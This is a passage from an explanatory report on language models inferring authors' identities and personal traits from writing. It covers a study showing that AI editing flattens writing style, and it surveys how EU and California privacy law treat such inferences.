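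Models could protect writers by refusing to name them, but they rarely do. Fable and Opus refused most often, but each refused for fewer than 2% of the texts when the researchers used the companies' programming interfaces. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%), compared with 14 through the programming interface. So a company can probably make refusals much more common without retraining the model, although the researchers don't explain the difference.

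Refusals would not stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer. But the open model in this study was much worse at naming writers, so refusals by the leading companies' models could still help while that gap lasts.

Deleting old posts doesn't remove what an existing model has learned from them. It may keep the posts out of future training data, but only if nobody has copied them. A writer whom models already recognize may be safest leaving out distinctive facts and opinions as well as changing the wording. That can defeat the purpose of writing, since a complaint without its details may not persuade anyone.

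### What AI editing does to everyone's style

Many people have AI edit their writing without meaning to hide anything. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such editing in more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026.

The researchers first measured how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text in Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this variation declined in all three. It had already been falling in the abstracts, so ChatGPT can't explain the whole decline there. On Reddit and in the abstracts, months with more AI-written text tended to precede months with less variation. The news articles showed no such reliable link.

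They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro edit texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. In most combinations of model and instruction, the variation in complexity fell by 21% to 50%. This comparison is better evidence that AI editing makes texts more alike, because it uses the same texts before and after editing. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, however, their complexity varied slightly more than before, but the increase could be due to chance.

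Sourati and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict traits from people's original writing and tested them on the edited versions. The table gives the F1 scores, with the last column showing how much of the classifier's lead over random guessing disappeared:

| | Original | AI-edited | Random guessing | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
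| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Performance fell by only about six percentage points on average, but the classifiers had not been far above chance before the editing. Editing removed nearly all the evidence they had used to infer age, and a third to a half of what they had used for the other traits.

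An observer could probably recover some of that loss. The classifiers had learned only from unedited writing, and one trained on AI-edited text might detect clues that remain after editing. A modern language model could also use the content, which the editing was meant to preserve.

Editing also led the classifiers to predict "older", "male" and "Democrat" more often. A teenager who has a chatbot polish a message may therefore seem older, as the 17-year-old did in the formal exam answer. The shift would not protect an older male Democrat, because those predictions would be correct.

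Some of the reported losses of individual clues are smaller than they sound. The researchers count the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that weakened, but the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. It lost statistical significance, which is a poor measure of how much it changed. The tendency of women to use more negative-emotion words than men shrank much more, from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09. The link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words remained fully intact.

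Losing these differences could make language-based assessments less reliable in mental healthcare and recruitment, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study. A clinician might miss a change in how a patient writes. Routine editing could also gradually remove regional and social features from written English, including ones that people use deliberately to express who they are.

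How much people lose by disguising their writing depends on how much of it they edit. Someone who disguises one anonymous complaint gives up very little and may keep their job. Having AI polish every message removes much more of a person's own style but adds limited privacy, because the subjects they discuss still reveal a lot. Widespread editing could help people hide by making more texts look alike, but anyone who kept writing in their own way would then be easier to recognize.

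### Whether a guess is personal data

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data in Article 4(1) as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to be true or come from that person. If a company records "probably a teenager" beside a French user's account, that guess is personal data, even if the user is 45.

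The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has not always treated judgments about a person as personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), it held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. *Nowak* is closer to attribute inference because it concerns someone's writing and another person's assessment of it.

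Classifying an inference as personal data doesn't guarantee the person much protection. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people less control over inferences about them than over the information they provide. Someone can correct a wrong date of birth with a passport, but disproving a prediction that they are unreliable is much harder, and a company may cite trade secrets when they ask how it made the prediction.

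Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences before using them. A company would explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether its methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge the result. An employer who wanted to guess applicants' ages from their cover letters would struggle to show that its methods were accurate and reliable, because models often mistake formality for age. Even if the guesses were accurate, the employer would still have to explain why cover letters are an acceptable basis for guessing age and why age is relevant to hiring.

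Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether the author of an anonymous text is identifiable depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the CJEU held that opinions relate to the people who express them, but that comments with a code in place of the author's name are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the author. The claim that a recipient can't identify the author is weaker when a model can name a prolific blogger from a single unsigned text.

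In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR, so that information would be personal data only for organizations reasonably likely to be able to identify the person. Evidence about what models can infer would matter even more under such a rule.

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR also excludes purely personal or household activities, so the law would generally not apply to someone who pastes a friend's message into a chatbot out of curiosity.

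### Guesses about religion, politics and other sensitive traits

Article 9(1) of the GDPR bars organizations from processing some kinds of personal data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies, for example because the person has given explicit consent or has clearly made the data public. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* quotes the article's list, which includes data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life and sexual orientation.

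In case C-184/20, the CJEU (2022) ruled that this protection extends to any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" one of the listed traits. A Lithuanian law required certain people to declare their private interests, and an official body published the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the court reasoned that readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. Publishing the name therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

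A company that used chat histories to label its European users by religion or politics would need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. It would need one even if the labels were wrong, because the CJEU held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. Age, gender and home region are not on Article 9's list, so guesses about them get only the GDPR's ordinary protection.

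The ruling's meaning is less clear for text from which nobody has yet inferred anything. Habitual "be" is some evidence that a writer is Black, and a question about how to perform a prayer is strong evidence of religion. If every clue like these made a message sensitive, companies would need an exception to store a large share of ordinary conversations. That is a reason to expect courts to require more than a slight statistical association.

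Existing rulings give companies only limited support for a narrower reading. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else, so the inference needn't be certain. In the Meta case, it held that the company's aim doesn't matter. But these cases concerned purchases and visits to particular websites. To apply them to a dialect, a court would have to decide how probable an inference must be before a text "reveals" anything.

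A leaked draft of the Commission's 2025 proposal would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have undone much of C-184/20. The published proposal dropped this limit but would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems or their training data despite efforts to keep them out.

### The EU AI Act and California

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits biometric categorization systems that infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies only to systems that rely on biometric data, which Article 3(34) defines as the result of technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics.

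The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's prohibitions discuss a separate ban on recognizing emotions, and there they treat the way a person types as biometric, but not the text itself. By the same reasoning, the Act would prohibit a system that infers religion from a recorded voice but not one that infers it from the words of a chat, although someone could argue that writing style is a behavioral characteristic too. The GDPR is therefore the more important limit for ordinary text.

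California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or attitudes (Civil Code section 1798.140(v)(1)(K)). In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see inferences a business has generated itself, even if it drew them from public information. The law covers only businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as a minimum revenue.

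California also lets people limit how businesses use sensitive personal information, including information that reveals racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or union membership. Its list doesn't include political opinions, so a guess about how someone votes has special protection in the EU but not in California. Purpose also matters more in California, where the right to limit use doesn't apply if a business collects or processes the information without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a person (Section 1798.121(d)).

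Regulations that took effect in January 2026 go further for job applicants, employees and students. A business must assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer traits such as aptitude, reliability or economic situation from systematic observation of these people. The regulations don't ban the inference.

All these rules are easiest to apply when someone records the guess. If a company labels the teacher "low income", she could ask to see the label and object to it. But if a chatbot just simplifies its answers because of how she writes, there may be no record for her to request.
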